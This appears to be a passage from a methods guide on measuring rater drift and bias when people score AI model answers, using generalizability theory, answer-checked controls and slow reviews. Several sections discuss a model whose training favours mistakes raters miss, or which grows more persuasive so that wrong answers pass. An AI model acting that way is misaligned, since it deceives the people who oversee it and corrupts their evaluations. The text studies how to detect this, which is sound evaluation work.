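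Contact between the groups can hide an effect. Raters who work with the model may discuss hard cases with the others, or their questions may lead a manager to rewrite everyone's instructions. If the other raters pick up 40% of the shift this way, a true effect of 0.5 will look like 0.3, and the evaluators will need about 112 raters per group to detect it.

Assigning whole teams to one condition or the other reduces this contact, but teammates' scores tend to change together, so each extra teammate adds less information. For teams of ten whose members' changes have a correlation of 0.1, the required number of raters rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so the experiment needs about eight teams per group instead of 41 individuals. Whether the larger sample is worthwhile depends on how much the raters talk to each other. Raters who work from home and never meet can probably still be randomised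 individually.

### Why the other raters should have a model too

The experiment measures different things depending on what the comparison group does for the six weeks. If those raters do no rating, a difference between the groups may come from practice. If they rate human writing, it may come from reading AI text in general. If they rate a second, unrelated model, the experiment can isolate effects specific to the first model.

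Suppose half of the anchors are answers by model A and half are by model B. The invented changes of +0.6 and +0.1 might break down like this:

| | Change on A's answers | Change on B's answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters who worked with A | +0.9 | +0.3 | +0.6 |
| Raters who worked with B | 0.0 | +0.2 | +0.1 |

The raters who worked with A raised their scores for A's answers by 0.9 points more than the other group did, but raised their scores for B's answers by only 0.1 points more. They seem to have come to prefer A's way of writing. If their scores had risen by 0.6 points for both models' answers, and the other group's by 0.1 points for both, general leniency would be the better explanation.

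The comparison still can't detect an influence that A and B share. If A and B both write in the same confident tone and both groups of raters come to expect it, the groups will change together. A third group that spends the six weeks rating human writing would help reveal this, but it would require another 41 raters.

### Raters, answers and occasions

Evaluators can use generalizability theory to decide whether to spend money on more raters, more answers or more occasions. It estimates how much of the overall variance in scores comes from each source, such as raters or weeks. The Rasch model of drift instead estimates how strict a particular rater is in a particular week.

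Suppose raters score the same answers on several occasions, with these invented results:

| Source of variance | What it means | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Some answers score higher than others | 1.00 |
| Raters | Some raters are stricter | 0.20 |
| Occasions | Everyone is stricter on some days | 0.04 |
| Answers × raters | Raters disagree about particular answers | 0.30 |
| Answers × occasions | Particular answers go up or down for everyone | 0.02 |
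| Raters × occasions | Individual raters drift | 0.10 |
| The rest | Unexplained error | 0.50 |

The error in an answer's average score then depends on how many raters and occasions contribute to it:

error variance = (0.20 + 0.30) ÷ raters + (0.04 + 0.02) ÷ occasions + (0.10 + 0.50) ÷ (raters × occasions)

One rater on one occasion gives an error variance of 1.16. Four scores from the same rater on different occasions reduce it to about 0.67, while one score from each of four raters reduces it to about 0.34. With 100 raters on a single day, the error variance is still 0.07, mostly from the two occasion terms.

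*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) applies the same reasoning to automated graders, using simulated data. Repeated scores from one model and one prompt agreed closely, at 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but the generalizability of a single score across other suitable models and prompts was 0.74. Averaging five repeats raised generalizability to 0.78, while averaging four scores from two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88.

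The theory is more useful for planning an exposure experiment than for testing its result. An experiment with one round of scoring before exposure and one after has only two occasions, too few to estimate how much scores vary between occasions. With only three models, Kishore got a 95% interval for the variance between models that ran from 0.02 to more than 4.

The evaluators also choose the exposure, whereas the raters and answers are samples of the many they could have used. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory (2025)*, which compares human and AI scoring of essays, similarly treats individual raters and tasks as samples but the type of rater as a fixed condition. Treating the anchors as a sample shows whether the shift would probably appear on other answers too, which having more raters score the same ten anchors can't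 establish.

### When every rater falls for it at once

Suppose a model adopts a tone that raises every rater's score by 1.5 points from the first reading. An answer that deserves a 5 gets a 6.5 from both a rater who has worked with the model for six weeks and one who started this morning. The rotation test shows no difference between them because the influence is immediate. In generalizability theory, the extra points count as part of the answer's quality.

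Kishore built a bias of this kind into the simulated data by having every automated grader give longer answers more credit than the simulated human raters did. The graders' combined scores still passed the usual checks of agreement with the human scores (r = 0.88). The bias appeared only when Kishore compared the gap between the two sets of scores with answer length, and this worked only because the human scores did not contain the bias. Replacing one group of raters with another, or with several automated graders that share the same errors, may not provide scores free of the bias for comparison.

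The evaluators therefore need answers whose quality they have established in some other way. They can run a program on a full set of tests, work out a sum independently or look up a quotation in the original book. They then mix these answers into the raters' ordinary work. Here is an invented result for wrong answers from an old and a new version of a model:

| Share of wrong answers accepted | Old version | New version |
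|---|---|---|
| Raters new to the model | 40% | 60% |
| Raters who have worked with it | 50% | 70% |

If raters were randomly assigned to work with the model, the 10-point gap between the rows measures carry-over. The 20-point gap between the columns is the same for new and experienced raters, so rotation would not have revealed it.

The new version may have become more persuasive, or it may have learned to answer the easy questions, so that its remaining wrong answers are harder to spot. Comparing only questions that both versions got wrong, as Wen and colleagues did, largely rules out the second explanation. The evaluators also need enough wrong answers to estimate the gap precisely. If new raters judge 100 wrong answers from each version, once each, the interval around the 20-point gap runs from about 6 to 34 points.

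Planting errors by hand is quicker than checking a model's own answers. A developer who changes one date in a correct answer knows exactly what is wrong with it, and can leave the tone and layout unchanged. But a planted error may be much easier to catch than one the model makes itself, particularly after training has favoured mistakes that raters miss. Planted errors are good for checking whether raters are paying attention, but evaluators have to verify a random sample of the model's own answers to find out whether it misleads raters.

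### When nobody knows the right score

A letter of condolence or advice about whether to change jobs has no answer key, but parts of such answers may still be checkable. For example, a lawyer can verify the deadlines and legal claims in advice about a landlord dispute, even if nobody can prove that its tone is right. Scoring the checkable and uncheckable parts separately would at least show whether approval is rising without any improvement in accuracy.

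Evaluators can also measure later outcomes, as Ball and colleagues did with recalls. They might count how many programs need repairs within a month, or how many users return with the same problem. Such outcomes arrive late and have many causes. The model can also influence some of them, since a user who wrongly believes a problem is solved won't come back to complain.

Evaluators could also check ordinary five-minute ratings against slower reviews, giving a few reviewers an hour per answer, access to sources and instructions to look for faults. Suppose the quick score rises from 7.0 to 7.8 between versions while the slow score rises from 6.8 to 6.9. The gap has grown from 0.2 to 0.9, which is a good reason to distrust most of the apparent improvement. The slow reviewers may also be wrong, but they have had more opportunity to notice faults.

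Some disagreements will remain after this. If raters who have worked with a model give its poems 7.6 and other raters give them 7.1, neither group is necessarily mistaken. The developers have to decide whether the model should write for new readers or regular ones. Until they do, they should report both scores, because averaging them to 7.35 would hide the disagreement.
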